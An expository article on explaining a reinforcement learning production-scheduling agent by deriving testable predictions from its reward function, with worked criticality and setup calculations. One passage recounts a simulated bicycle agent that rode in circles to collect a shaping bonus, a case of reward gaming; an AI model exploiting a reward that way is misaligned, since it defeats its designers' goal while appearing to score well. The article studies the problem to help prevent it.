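# Deriving and testing hypotheses about a reinforcement learning agent from its reward function

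## Why a trained agent needs explaining, and the factory case

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, without being shown the right ones. Its designers write a formula that scores the outcome of each decision, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent until its total score over time is high. Such agents have outplayed humans at Go, and researchers have applied them to traffic signals, robots and factory schedules. Their decisions come without explanations. But because the designers know the scoring formula, they can use it to predict which conditions should make each decision more or less likely, then check those predictions against what the agent does.

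### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and picks one of the available *actions*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Under some policies, the agent always picks the same action in a given state, while other policies assign each action a probability and the agent picks at random according to those probabilities.

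Training aims at the sum of rewards over a whole run, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 ten steps from now adds only about 3.5 to the sum. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) gives reasons for discounting, including that distant rewards are less certain and that the sum stays finite even when the run never ends.

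An action also affects which states come next, so its immediate reward is a poor guide to whether it was a good choice. Many algorithms therefore learn a *value estimate*, a forecast of the discounted sum of rewards from some point onwards. One such estimate, $Q(s,a)$, forecasts this sum if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. For example, a scheduler may avoid a shortage tomorrow by changing over a machine now. The changeover's immediate reward is negative, but its value can still be the highest of the available actions.

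If a problem has only a few states, its policy could be a table that anyone can read. Real problems have far too many states for that, so engineers use a neural network. The network takes in numbers describing the state, passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and outputs a probability for each action. It uses the same weights for all kinds of states. Usually no single weight stands for "stock is low" or "changeovers are expensive", so reading the weights does little to explain why the agent acted as it did.

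Even experts can't always explain an agent's decision from watching it. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) recount in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* that when the Go program AlphaGo surprised commentators with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, the DeepMind researcher David Silver reportedly had no insight into the move until he had gone through the program's calculations. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that schedules production for a German maker of household appliances. They point out that even a carefully chosen reward and promising results don't show why the agent made a particular decision.

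A high total reward is not enough reassurance about an agent, because the reward covers only what the designers managed to write down. Bekkemoen argues that explanations matter because important considerations in deployment, such as robustness to unfamiliar conditions, are often hard to state formally. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and finds no consensus on how to classify them.

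### Reward terms, features and signs

Suppose the designers of a robot vacuum cleaner reward it for each gram of dirt it picks up and penalize it heavily if its battery runs flat away from the charging dock. The reward and the penalty are each a *reward term*. The robot's state includes the battery charge, the distance to the dock and a dust sensor reading, and each of these input variables is a *feature*.

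The battery term suggests that the robot is less likely to head for the dock when its charge is higher. This is a *sign prediction*, here with a minus sign, because it links a higher value of one feature to a lower chance of one action, without specifying how strong the effect is. Someone with a log of the robot's trips could test it by comparing how often the robot returns at 90% charge and at 10%. If it returns equally often, either the robot has not learned what its designers intended or the prediction overlooked something, such as the dock being in the dirtiest room.

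### Explaining by inputs and explaining by objectives

Most methods for explaining neural networks only link the input to the output. For the vacuum cleaner, such a method might show that a battery reading of 12% pushed the network's output towards "return to dock". Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) argue in *Levels of explainable artificial intelligence for human-aligned conversational explanations* that these explanations rarely give any insight into an agent's motivations, and they propose a series of levels instead. The lowest level, a *zero-order* explanation, links input to output. A *first-order* explanation refers to the agent's current goal: the robot returned because it would have lost more reward by running flat than it would have gained by cleaning up the remaining dirt. Higher levels add other actors' intentions and cultural expectations, which have little bearing on a machine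 that orders production lots.

The first-order explanation needs the reward function because the input-output link fits more than one objective. A second robot's designers might reward it for being in its dock by evening, when people come home. Its battery also tends to be low by then, so a network trained on that reward could rely on the battery reading too, and an input-output method would return much the same report for both robots. The robots differ in what training rewarded, which is recorded in the designers' files, outside the network.

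Dazeley and colleagues argue that citing an agent's goal explains almost nothing if the agent has only one fixed goal, because every action gets the same explanation, that it was the best one available. Citing a goal is more informative when several goals compete. In their example, an agent passes over the fastest action for a safer one, and the explanation tells the listener that safety took priority over speed. So a reward function with several terms is a much better source of explanations than one with a single term.

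The same survey also cautions that an agent without a model of its environment does not predict the effects of its actions and connect them to a goal. On this account, it acquires something closer to a habit. The reward shaped the habit during training, but the finished policy need not contain anything that corresponds to "avoid running flat". This seems right, and it means that a first-order explanation of a trained network is an inference from how the network was trained. The explanation could be false of that particular network, so it needs testing.

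### The factory agent

The scheduling agent that Fischer and colleagues examined comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Two-Stage Permutation Flow Shop Scheduling* (Müller, Grumbach and Kattenstroth, 2024), which developed the approach for a production line at the appliance maker Miele & Cie. KG. There, it clearly beat a state-of-the-art genetic algorithm (a search method that derives good schedules from earlier ones).

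The line has two stages. A single pre-assembly station makes eight types of semi-finished product, one type at a time, and puts them into a buffer of limited size. Four final-assembly stations take products from the buffer, each following its own predefined schedule. A final-assembly station stands idle while the buffer lacks the product it needs next. Switching the pre-assembly station from one type to another can take setup effort, and the amount depends on which type follows which. The company wants to minimize idle time and, among schedules with equal idle time, to minimize setup effort. These aims conflict because long runs of one product reduce setup effort but let the other products run out.

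The agent controls one thing, the order in which the pre-assembly station makes products. It has eight actions, one per product type, and each action produces a lot of 50 units of that type. A week's plan takes about 300 such decisions. Müller, Grumbach and Sabatelli (2024), in *Smaller Batches, Bigger Gains?*, a follow-up study of the same line, found that only three to five actions are available on average at each step, because an *action mask* blocks product types that nobody will need again before the end of the planning period. Even with three options per step, that leaves on the order of $10^{143}$ possible sequences. (The mask also matters for explanation. If the agent never makes a product that the mask has ruled out, its reward had nothing to do with it.)

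The state consists of five groups of features:

- for each product, the demand over the next 24 hours, after allowing for what the buffer already holds
- for each product, the demand until the end of the planning period, with the same allowance
- for each product, how long the stock in the buffer will last if the station makes no more of it
- the overall fill level of the buffer
- which product the station made last, coded as eight inputs of which one is 1 and the rest are 0

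Four of these groups hold one number per product and the fill level is a single number, so the network has 33 inputs.

Müller and colleagues write the reward in that follow-up as

$$r = r_{\text{crit}} + r_{\text{mgn}} - \alpha_{\text{se}}\, q_{\tau,\tau'}$$

The first term penalizes *criticality*, which for a single product is the ratio

$$C = \frac{\text{demand over the next 24 hours}}{\text{time the stock will last}}$$

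A product's criticality is the remaining demand for it divided by the time its stock will last. If final assembly needs 100 more units within a day and the stock will last five hours, criticality is 20. If the stock would last ten hours and the remaining demand were the same, criticality would be 10. A larger stock actually lowers criticality in two ways, because it lasts longer and also reduces the remaining demand. Criticality is not one of the network's 33 inputs. Fischer and colleagues assume that the network learned the ratio from the remaining demand and the time the stock will last.

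The second term, $r_{\text{mgn}}$, is an extra penalty that applies when the stock of any product type would last less than 30 minutes. In the third term, $q_{\tau,\tau'}$ is the setup effort of switching from type $\tau$ to type $\tau'$, and the weight $\alpha_{\text{se}}$ sets how much criticality a unit of setup effort counts as. The first two terms are never positive and the third can only lower the reward, so the agent gets no reward for production itself. A high total means only that it kept the penalties small.

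Idle time, which the company cares about most, does not appear in the formula. A bad decision leads to idle stations only after a delay. By then the agent has made many other decisions, which makes it hard for the training algorithm to link the idle time to the decision that caused it. High criticality and low stocks show up immediately, so Müller and colleagues use them as stand-ins for future idle time, a technique called *reward shaping*. An explanation of the agent therefore has to account for an extra step between its reward and the company's goal. "It made product 8 because product 8 was critical" is closer to what training rewarded than "It made product 8 to avoid idle time", which describes the designers' purpose.

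The formula differs from the company's purpose in a second way. The company ranks idle time strictly ahead of setup effort, whereas a weighted sum lets a large enough saving on setups outweigh some added criticality. Fischer and colleagues at one point describe idle times as only "slightly prioritized", which fits the sum better than the ranking. The follow-up study introduced the strict order through the training sequence and the selection of plans. In the first two of three training tasks, $\alpha_{\text{se}}$ was zero, so the agent learned to keep products in stock before setups reduced its reward. It moved on from a task only once idle time averaged under 100 seconds per run over the last 100 runs. After training, the researchers had each agent draw up 20 plans and kept the one with the least setup effort among those with the least idle time.

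Judging by the same study, such a reward does not completely determine an agent's behavior. The researchers trained ten agents at each of ten lot sizes, using PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard training algorithm). At a lot size of 20, all ten agents produced plans without idle time, but the setup effort in their best plans ranged from 147 to 239, although they were trained with the same reward. At the usual lot size of 50, the range was only 219 to 238, though similar totals don't prove that the agents made similar decisions. The spread at 20 shows that two agents with the same reward can learn quite different policies, so reading the reward function cannot replace examining the agent.

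Each training run for the agent in the explanation study also used one of six weeks, chosen at random, with different demand and buffer sizes. This variation was meant to make the policy robust to changing conditions.

Fischer and colleagues apply the levels of explanation to this agent. The zero-order explanation is that the agent receives the state and takes an action. A first-order explanation says which objective took priority, which may depend on the values of the features. Saying that criticality took priority in some state means that the penalties for critical stock plausibly outweighed the setup effort there. The reward weights stayed the same across states, and Fischer and colleagues describe nothing in the agent that amounts to a switch between objectives.

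### From reward function to testable hypothesis

Developers first split the reward function into its terms and state in plain words what each one discourages. They add what production planners know about the line, together with simple statistics of the agent's past decisions, such as which products it produced and how well stocked they were. From all this, they write hypotheses about which features should make which actions more or less likely. In an example from Fischer and colleagues, the line needs products in the buffer and the agent incurs a penalty when stock gets too low, so the agent should produce more when the buffer is low. The developers then apply an explanation method to the trained network. Fischer and colleagues used feature attributions, which are numbers for how much each input pushed the output towards or away from an action. If the attributions agree with the hypothesis,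 it can serve as the explanation given to planners, since it already names the objective and the circumstances in words they use. If they disagree, Fischer and colleagues conclude that something is wrong, and that the developers must either revise the system or bring in context that the hypothesis left out. The hypothesis has to come before the attributions, because one written afterwards to fit them will agree with them whatever they are.

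## What a reward term predicts about an agent's choices

### From a term to a sign

A reward function with several terms is a weighted sum. If $r_k$ is one term and $w_k$ is its weight, then

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

The expected total of a sum equals the sum of the expected totals, so the value estimate splits in the same way:

$$Q(s,a) = w_1 Q_1(s,a) + w_2 Q_2(s,a) + \dots + w_n Q_n(s,a)$$

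Here $Q_k(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total of term $k$ alone if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. For the robot vacuum cleaner, $Q_1$ would predict grams of dirt and $Q_2$ flat batteries.

An agent that picks the action with the highest value prefers $a$ to an alternative $a'$ when

$$\sum_k w_k \left[ Q_k(s,a) - Q_k(s,a') \right] > 0$$

Only differences between the actions' totals affect the choice. A feature has a plus sign for action $a$ under a given term if a higher value of the feature, with the other features fixed, raises the term's weighted total more for $a$ than for any other action. It has a minus sign if the higher value raises that total less for $a$ than for any other action. A feature that shifts the totals of all actions equally has no sign, however much it affects the reward. For example, a dustier home increases the dirt that the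 robot can expect to collect by the same amount whether it turns left or right, so overall dustiness predicts neither turn.

Some policies choose actions at random but give better actions higher probabilities. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, tabulates one common rule, the Boltzmann policy, which makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated reward. Two actions that score 4.9 and 5.1 get probabilities of 45% and 55%. At 4 and 6 the probabilities are 12% and 88%, and at 1 and 9 the agent practically always takes the better action. Widening the gap always shifts the odds in the same direction, but the size of the shift depends on how close the scores were, so the reward function supports predictions about the direction of an effect but not its strength. The prediction is weaker for an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated reward,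 because most small changes in a feature don't alter its choice, and a plus sign means only that the action never becomes less likely.

### What one more lot is worth

With $d$ for a product's remaining 24-hour demand and $b$ for how long its stock will last, criticality is $C = d/b$ and its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial d} = \frac{1}{b}, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial b} = -\frac{d}{b^2}$$

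Criticality thus rises with demand and falls with stock. Fischer and colleagues list the values for a decision at which the agent switched from product 5 to product 8. On the scale of the network's inputs, product 8 had $d = 0.191$ and $b = 0.174$, which gives a criticality of 1.098. The slopes at that point are about 5.7 and −6.3, so an extra 0.01 of demand would raise criticality by 0.057 and an extra 0.01 of stock would lower it by about 0.06.

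These slopes don't yet give a sign for a choice, because the agent pays for product 8's high criticality whichever product it makes next. What matters is how much of the penalty a lot of product 8 would remove. If a lot reduces the remaining demand by $m$ and makes the stock last longer by $h$, criticality falls by

$$\Delta C = \frac{d}{b} - \frac{d-m}{b+h} = \frac{dh + bm}{b(b+h)}$$

as long as $d$ is at least $m$. (If $d$ is smaller, the lot covers all of the remaining demand and criticality falls by the full $d/b$.) For fixed $m$ and $h$, $\Delta C$ grows with $d$ and shrinks with $b$, so the signs carry over from criticality to the choice.

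By the agent's next decision, after one lot of product 8, $d$ had fallen to 0.175 and $b$ had risen to 0.200. Criticality had fallen by 0.223 to 0.875. The next lot lowered it by only 0.159, to 0.716, so each further lot was worth less. If the starting stock had been enough to last twice as long, the same $m$ and $h$ would have lowered criticality by only 0.081. If demand had been twice as high, the fall would have been 0.365.

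The observed fall understates the lot's value. If the station had made something else, final assembly would have kept using up the stock of product 8, and the product's criticality would have risen.

### When a changeover pays

Suppose the station last made product $i$. Another lot of $i$ takes no setup effort, while a change to product $j$ costs the agent $\alpha_{\text{se}}\, q_{ij}$. Suppose also that the criticality penalty adds up the criticalities of all products. (If it covered only the highest one, small changes in the other products' stocks would have no immediate effect on the reward.) Looking one step ahead, the agent should change over when

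$$\Delta C_j - \Delta C_i > \alpha_{\text{se}}\, q_{ij}$$

At the decision described above, product 5 had no remaining demand for the next 24 hours, so another lot of it could not lower its criticality, and the left side is 0.223. The agent should therefore change to product 8 if the weighted setup penalty were 0.15, but not if it were 0.30. With twice the stock of product 8, the left side would be 0.081, and the agent should stay with product 5 at either penalty. More stock of product 8 therefore favors making product 5 over product 8.

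A full comparison uses discounted totals, because the agent incurs the setup penalty once but the extra stock keeps criticality down for several steps. If the reduction of 0.223 lasts three steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, its discounted total is $0.223 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.604$, which exceeds a setup penalty of 0.30. The agent may also have to change back. If it returns to product 5 four steps later with the same penalty, the second changeover adds $0.9^4 \times 0.30 = 0.197$. The total penalty is then 0.497, which is still less than 0.604. In general, the agent should change over when the weighted fall in expected criticality exceeds the weighted rise in expected setup effort.

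This rule also produces runs of the same product. Once the station has changed to product 8, further lots need no setup, so the agent can keep making product 8 even when another product would benefit slightly more. It changes again only when the other product's advantage outweighs the changeover. In the recorded week, the agent made product 8 in one run of four lots and one of nine.

Fischer and colleagues illustrate the setup hypothesis with four decisions at which the agent made product 5 again after having just made it. The illustration is weak because product 5 was also critical at those decisions, with criticality values of 0.887, 0.784, 0.735 and 0.732. Both reward terms favored product 5 unless another product was considerably more critical, and they give no figures for the other products. The lot of product 5 that the agent made just before changing to product 8 is a better example,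 because product 5's criticality was zero by then and gave no immediate reason to make it.

### The table of predicted signs

The table gives the signs of the direct effects for the action "make product $j$", with all other features fixed. Here $k$ is any other product.

| Feature | Sign through criticality | Sign through setup effort |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour demand for $j$ | plus | none |
| How long the stock of $j$ will last | minus if $d_j > 0$, otherwise none | none |
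| 24-hour demand for $k$ | minus | none |
| How long the stock of $k$ will last | plus if $d_k > 0$, otherwise none | none |
| Station last made $j$ | none | plus |
| Station last made $k$ | none | minus compared with having last made $j$ |
| Demand for $j$ until the end of the week | plus, but only through later criticality | none |
| Demand for $k$ until the end of the week | minus, but only through later criticality | none |
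| Overall fill level of the buffer | none | none |

The plus sign for the last product is the firmest entry. After the next lot, it no longer matters which product came before it, so this feature affects the agent's total only through the immediate setup penalty. Having last made $j$ instead of $k$ improves the case for $j$ over a third product $l$ by

$$\alpha_{\text{se}} \left( q_{kj} + q_{jl} - q_{kl} \right)$$

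This is never negative as long as changing directly from $k$ to $l$ takes no more effort than changing by way of $j$. The reward function alone does not determine whether having last made product 5 rather than product 7 favors product 1, because that depends on which of the two changeovers takes less effort.

Fill level has no predicted direction of effect because the agent cannot pause and only decides which product to make. Fischer and colleagues introduce their method with the example that the agent should produce more when the buffer is low. This example therefore makes sense only when applied to each product separately.

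The condition on demand comes from the slope $-d/b^2$, which is zero when $d$ is zero. A product with no demand beyond its existing stock in the next 24 hours has zero criticality, whether its stock will last two days or five. This was the case at practically every decision for products 2, 3, 4 and 6 in the factory record, because their average 24-hour demand was zero and demand can't be negative. Demand until the end of the week was also zero for products 3, 4 and 6, and it averaged 0.00025 for product 2, compared with 0.857 for product 8.

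So for half of the product types, the criticality hypothesis doesn't predict whether the length of time the stock will last has a positive or negative effect. The agent made none of these four products, and for three of them the action mask alone could explain this. A count of matching signs should exclude their stocks, because a positive or negative effect of product 6's stock, for example, neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis.

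### When no sign follows

A single feature can affect two reward terms in ways that favor opposite choices. When the robot vacuum cleaner is further from its dock, it is more likely to run out of battery on the way back, which favors returning soon. The longer trip also leaves less time for cleaning, which favors staying. The reward function predicts whether distance makes returning more or less likely only if someone can show that one effect outweighs the other in the states of interest.

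Fischer and colleagues expect a similar conflict in the factory. They argue that setup effort can reverse the effect of stock, because the agent may keep making a well-stocked product to avoid a changeover. But the setup penalty does not depend on stock, so more stock of product 5 still weakens the case for making product 5, even when the two terms favor different actions. A table of past decisions may show the opposite association, because a product's stock builds up while the agent keeps making it during a long run. That association would reflect how the features varied together and would not mean that the reward gives stock a positive sign.

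The same distinction applies to the last product made. According to Fischer and colleagues, having just made a product lowers the chance of making it again when another product is critical. The reward function does not imply this. In such a state the agent changes over despite the setup penalty, and it would have even more reason to make the critical product if the station were already set up for it. A hypothesis that allows the effect to have either sign can't fail a test. The researchers limit the exception somewhat by saying that a reversed sign should coincide with high criticality of the product made next.

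Where terms conflict, the result depends on their weights. Only the ratio of the weights matters, because multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant never changes which policies are best, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out. Predictions based on a known ratio can still be wrong. Müller and colleagues rescaled the criticality and margin penalties so that totals would be comparable across lot sizes. Their agents averaged a setup effort of 191 and a total reward of −362 with lots of 20 units, against 228 and −319 with lots of 50. The agents with small lots had less setup effort but a worse total, so they accepted more criticality. The researchers attribute this to these agents changing products more often when the setup penalty first came into force, which made the penalty a larger share of their reward at that point in training.

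The sign of an effect is harder to derive when the effect is delayed, because it can depend on the discount factor. Murphy describes a corridor in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal at one end and nothing for reaching the other end. With this same reward, the agent's preferences change with $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent prefers one direction only when it is right next to the goal. At $\gamma = 1$, both directions have the same value everywhere, since the agent can always turn round and reach the goal later. Only a factor in between, such as 0.9, favors the shortest path from every position.

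In the factory, the discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much demand later in the week influences the agent. The agent makes about 300 decisions in a five-day working week, or about 60 a day. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty one day ahead has a weight of about 0.002, so demand beyond the next 24 hours should hardly influence the agent. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight is 0.55, and the agent has good reason to prepare for that demand. The same applies to a product whose stock covers the next 24 hours but not the whole week. Its criticality is zero now, but stock that lasts longer would delay when it becomes critical.

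Predicted signs can also be wrong if they are derived from the designers' aim instead of the reward. Suppose product A's stock will last ten hours and final assembly needs 400 more units within a day, while product B's stock will last one hour and final assembly needs four more. Their criticalities are 40 and 4. If a lot of 50 makes A's stock last an hour longer, it lowers A's criticality by about 8, whereas a lot of B lowers B's by 4. Criticality therefore favors A, although running out of B could soon stop a station. The extra penalty for stocks of less than 30 minutes partly corrects this, and an agent that looks ahead would take it into account. But a planner who reasons only from idle time could predict the wrong product.

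### Terms that leave the best choice unchanged

Designers often add a reward term to guide an agent during training, but such a term can distort the agent's behavior. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified example, each step gives a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction gives a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then give a total of $2 - 1 = 1$, so the agent gains more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

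Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of term that avoids this. The designers assign every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the term

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the bicycle example without discounting, the potential could rise by 3 with each step towards the goal. Riding forward would then add 3 to the reward, and riding back would subtract 3. The total reward for the round trip would be −2, the same as without the bonus.

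The general proof is short. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted total of the added term is

$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \dots = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the last term vanishes as the run gets longer. What remains is

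$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

where $Q'$ is the value with the added term. The correction $\Phi(s)$ does not depend on the action. It lowers or raises all the actions in a state equally, so it predicts no signs for an optimal agent.

Klassen notes that the same equation holds for any policy, so the term also preserves near-optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a matching result for the "soft" value estimates behind some randomized policies, so the probabilities in those policies also stay the same. Runs that end need an extra condition, and Bahrpeyma (2026) gives the usual one in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, which is that the potential is zero in every final state. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added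 term may change which policy is best, unless it only rescales the reward.

A potential-based term does not predict an agent's choices, even when its formula seems to. If the factory's designers had kept idle time in the reward and added a bonus for reducing criticality, with minus total criticality as the potential, the bonus for each step would be the old criticality minus $\gamma$ times the new one. Assuming for simplicity that product 8's criticality would stay at 1.098 without a new lot, at $\gamma = 0.9$ a lot of product 8 would earn $1.098 - 0.9 \times 0.875 = 0.311$, and a lot of product 5 would earn 0.110, which is 0.201 less. But the next bonus starts from the new criticality, which is 0.223 lower after a lot of product 8. Discounted by 0.9, that is a loss of 0.201, which cancels the advantage exactly. A developer who read only the formula would expect the agent to favor products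 that are low in stock, but any such preference would have to come from the idle-time term.

The factory's actual criticality term penalizes the level of criticality at every step, not the change in it, so it does not cancel out. A lot that keeps criticality down for ten steps reduces ten penalties. The term therefore predicts signs, but Ng and colleagues' guarantee does not cover it. Müller and colleagues call their approach reward shaping, but they replaced idle time with criticality, and Bahrpeyma restricts the guarantee to terms added to a task reward that stays in place. So there is no proof that the best policy for the factory's reward also minimizes idle time. The empirical evidence is fairly good, since all ten agents could produce plans without idle time at every lot size from 20 to 90.

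Even a potential-based term may affect the choices of an agent that has not finished learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that the choice of potential affects how fast an agent learns, although it does not affect the optimal policy. Murphy mentions that, for agents that store their values in a table, adding the term is equivalent to starting training with the potential as the initial value estimate. Enough training overwrites a poor initial estimate, but an agent whose training stops early may still act on it.

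### The assumption that training succeeded

The signs in the table describe an agent that learned to get a high total reward, which a trained network may not have done. When Müller and colleagues trained ten agents with lots of 10 units, none met the final training criterion and none produced a plan without idle time. The reward had the same terms as for the successful agents, so the table would show the same signs for all of them. The researchers could train good agents with very small lots only after they changed the sequence of training tasks.

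Since the criticality ratio is not among the factory agent's inputs, a network could learn to respond to low stock but not to the ratio. It could still do well in weeks when the two usually coincide, but its choices would differ from the predictions when demand is unusual. An agent can also learn a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. Experiments that change the state or the reward can help detect this.

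## Hypotheses from domain knowledge and the record of decisions

A correctly derived sign may have no chance to appear in a given week, for instance because nobody needed the product. Developers therefore also study the *decision record*, the table of states the agent encountered and actions it took, and ask people who know the line what the patterns mean. Fischer and colleagues did this before settling on their hypotheses.

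### The factory record

Their record covers one week of synthetic data, which they designed to be realistic without revealing the company's own figures. It has 103 rows, one per decision, and 35 columns for the state and the action. (The caption of one chart mentions 113 decisions, and they don't explain the difference.)

The agent made product 5 more than five times as often as product 8, which came second with 13 lots. Product 5 therefore accounts for at least 66 of the 103 lots, so always guessing "product 5" would be right at least 64% of the time. The averages below are on the scale of the network's inputs.

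| Product | Lots made | Mean 24-hour demand | Mean demand to end of week | Mean time the stock will last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | most | 0.0635 | 1.000 | lowest of all |
| 8 | 13 | 0.0417 | 0.857 | reduced |
| 1 | third most | 0.0026 | 0.068 | reduced |
| 7 | fewest | 0.0138 | 0.331 | reduced |
| 2 | none | 0 | 0.00025 | close to the maximum |
| 3, 4, 6 | none | 0 | 0 | close to the maximum |

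Fischer and colleagues describe the order of the lots in enough detail to reconstruct it. The agent began with product 5, then made four lots of product 8 and a few of product 7. It returned to product 5, switched to product 1, then made 33 consecutive lots of product 5 and finished with nine lots of product 8. It changed products only six times in 103 decisions.

### What each statistic suggested

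Fischer and colleagues concluded from the production counts that the features of products the agent made should matter more than those of products it never made. They reasoned from domain knowledge that the line makes products because there is demand for them. If the agent made a product and neither demand for the product nor its stock seemed to influence the choice, they would suspect a fault in the agent's logic.

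The long runs suggested that having just made a product raises the chance of making it again, as expected from an agent that avoids setup effort. Some long runs are inevitable when one product dominates, but that doesn't explain the pattern, because randomly shuffling the same 103 lots would produce more than 25 changeovers on average. Heavy demand for product 5 is harder to rule out as a cause, because final assembly may use up the product about as fast as the station makes it.

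The stock averages suggested that the agent is more likely to make a product when its stock is low, but they support this less strongly than they seem to. The four unmade products had nearly full stocks, while product 5 had the lowest stock and the most lots. The stock feature measures how long the stock will last, so a product that final assembly doesn't need scores the maximum even if the buffer holds only a few units of it. The nearly full stocks of the unmade products therefore largely reflect zero demand. Product 5's low average mostly shows that final assembly uses a lot of it. Only a comparison between decisions can show whether the agent makes product 5 when its stock dips.

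The demand averages suggested that the agent would be more likely to make a product when demand for it was higher. Fischer and colleagues note that the agent made only products with some 24-hour demand, and that it made the product with the highest demand most. But the rest of the ranking doesn't fit. Product 7 had about five times the average demand of product 1, and the agent made it less often. A likely reason is that the feature records the demand left after subtracting stock, so every lot the agent makes lowers it. A product can have low remaining demand because the agent has already made plenty of it.

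Product 5's demand to the end of the week averaged exactly 1, which suggests that this input stayed at its maximum throughout. If so, it can't explain why the agent chose product 5 at some decisions and not others, and we can't use this record to test the sign of its effect.

The overall fill level of the buffer rose, especially after about the 50th decision. Knowledge of the line explains the rise, since pre-assembly works faster than final assembly. Final assembly also slowed from about the 60th decision, and the pre-assembly station then stocked up on products for later. Fischer and colleagues therefore place the critical phase, in which the agent had to balance idle time against setup effort, before that point. By the order of lots above, the run of 33 covered roughly decisions 62 to 94. This run is the record's most striking evidence of setup avoidance, but it came when staying with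 one product carried little risk.

### The hypotheses and their exceptions

Fischer and colleagues condensed all this into two hypotheses, one for each objective in the reward.

The *criticality hypothesis* is that high remaining demand for a product, low stock of it, or both should favor making it, and that low demand and high stock should count against it. The exception is when the next product in the sequence has higher demand or lower stock, in which case the agent should switch to that product. The current product's high demand, its low stock and the fact that the station last made it will then all count against making it again.

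The *setup hypothesis* is that having just made a product should raise the chance of making it again, even with ample stock and little demand, as long as no other product is critical. Its exception is the reversal already mentioned, which should occur only when the product made next is highly critical. (Whether hypotheses with such exceptions can still fail is a question for later.)

The side hypothesis about unmade products could mean either that the stock of product 6, for example, should have little influence on whether the agent makes product 5, or that no feature should make the agent much more likely to make product 6. Fischer and colleagues mostly check the second version, which is easier to satisfy. If the network gives an action almost no probability in any recorded state, no feature can change that probability much.

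The first version needs a better reason than the one given. We can predict from the reward function that product 6's stock has no effect because the product had no demand, whether or not the agent ever made it. If another product had started the week with a large stock and steady demand, the agent might never make it but still check at every decision that enough stock remained. That product's features would then matter a great deal.

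### Decisions that can separate the two hypotheses

Fischer and colleagues illustrate each hypothesis with four consecutive decisions. In the criticality example, the agent switches from product 5 (criticality 0) to product 8 (criticality 1.098). The setup hypothesis alone would have predicted another lot of product 5, so this decision is evidence that criticality matters. The two lots of product 8 that follow are much weaker evidence. Product 8 is still critical and the station is already set up for it, so both hypotheses predict the same choice.

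In the table's row for the changeover, the input for "the station last made product 5" is 0, although the station had just made product 5. The next two rows give the input for product 8 instead, so this is probably a labeling error.

The example would be more useful if it included product 8's criticality one decision earlier, when the agent still chose product 5. If the criticality was already 1.05, the agent tolerated that level to avoid a changeover and switched at 1.098, which would give a rough estimate of how heavily the agent weighs a changeover. If it was close to zero and jumped when a new order came within the 24-hour window, the agent reacted at once.

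The setup example, four consecutive lots of product 5, can't distinguish between the hypotheses, because product 5 was critical each time. The run may also have had a reason unrelated to setups. Product 5's stock stayed at 0.310 over three of the four decisions, so the station was only just keeping up with final assembly.

A choice is informative when the two hypotheses disagree about it, or when only one of them makes a prediction:

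| Product made last | Another product | Criticality predicts | Setup predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| critical | not critical | same product | same product |
| not critical | critical | changeover | same product |
| critical | more critical | changeover | same product |
| not critical | not critical | nothing | same product |

It would be good evidence for the setup hypothesis if the station last made product 5 and the agent makes it again, even though product 5 has no demand in the next 24 hours and product 8 has a criticality of 0.4. The action mask must have allowed product 8, and demand later in the week should not favor product 5. Two decisions with nearly the same stocks and demands but different last products would be stronger evidence. If the agent makes product 5 in one and product 8 in the other, the last product probably explains the difference.

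The record probably contains better examples than the ones Fischer and colleagues chose. Product 5's 24-hour demand averaged 0.0635 over the week, about a quarter of its level in the setup example. The agent must therefore have made dozens of lots of product 5 at a lower demand than in any of those four rows. For some of those lots, setup effort may have been the only reason to continue.

### Using the same record twice

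Fischer and colleagues wrote their hypotheses after studying the 103 decisions, then computed feature attributions for the same decisions. They describe the hypotheses as generated "in advance", which is true of the attributions, but they had already seen the choices of the network that the attributions describe.

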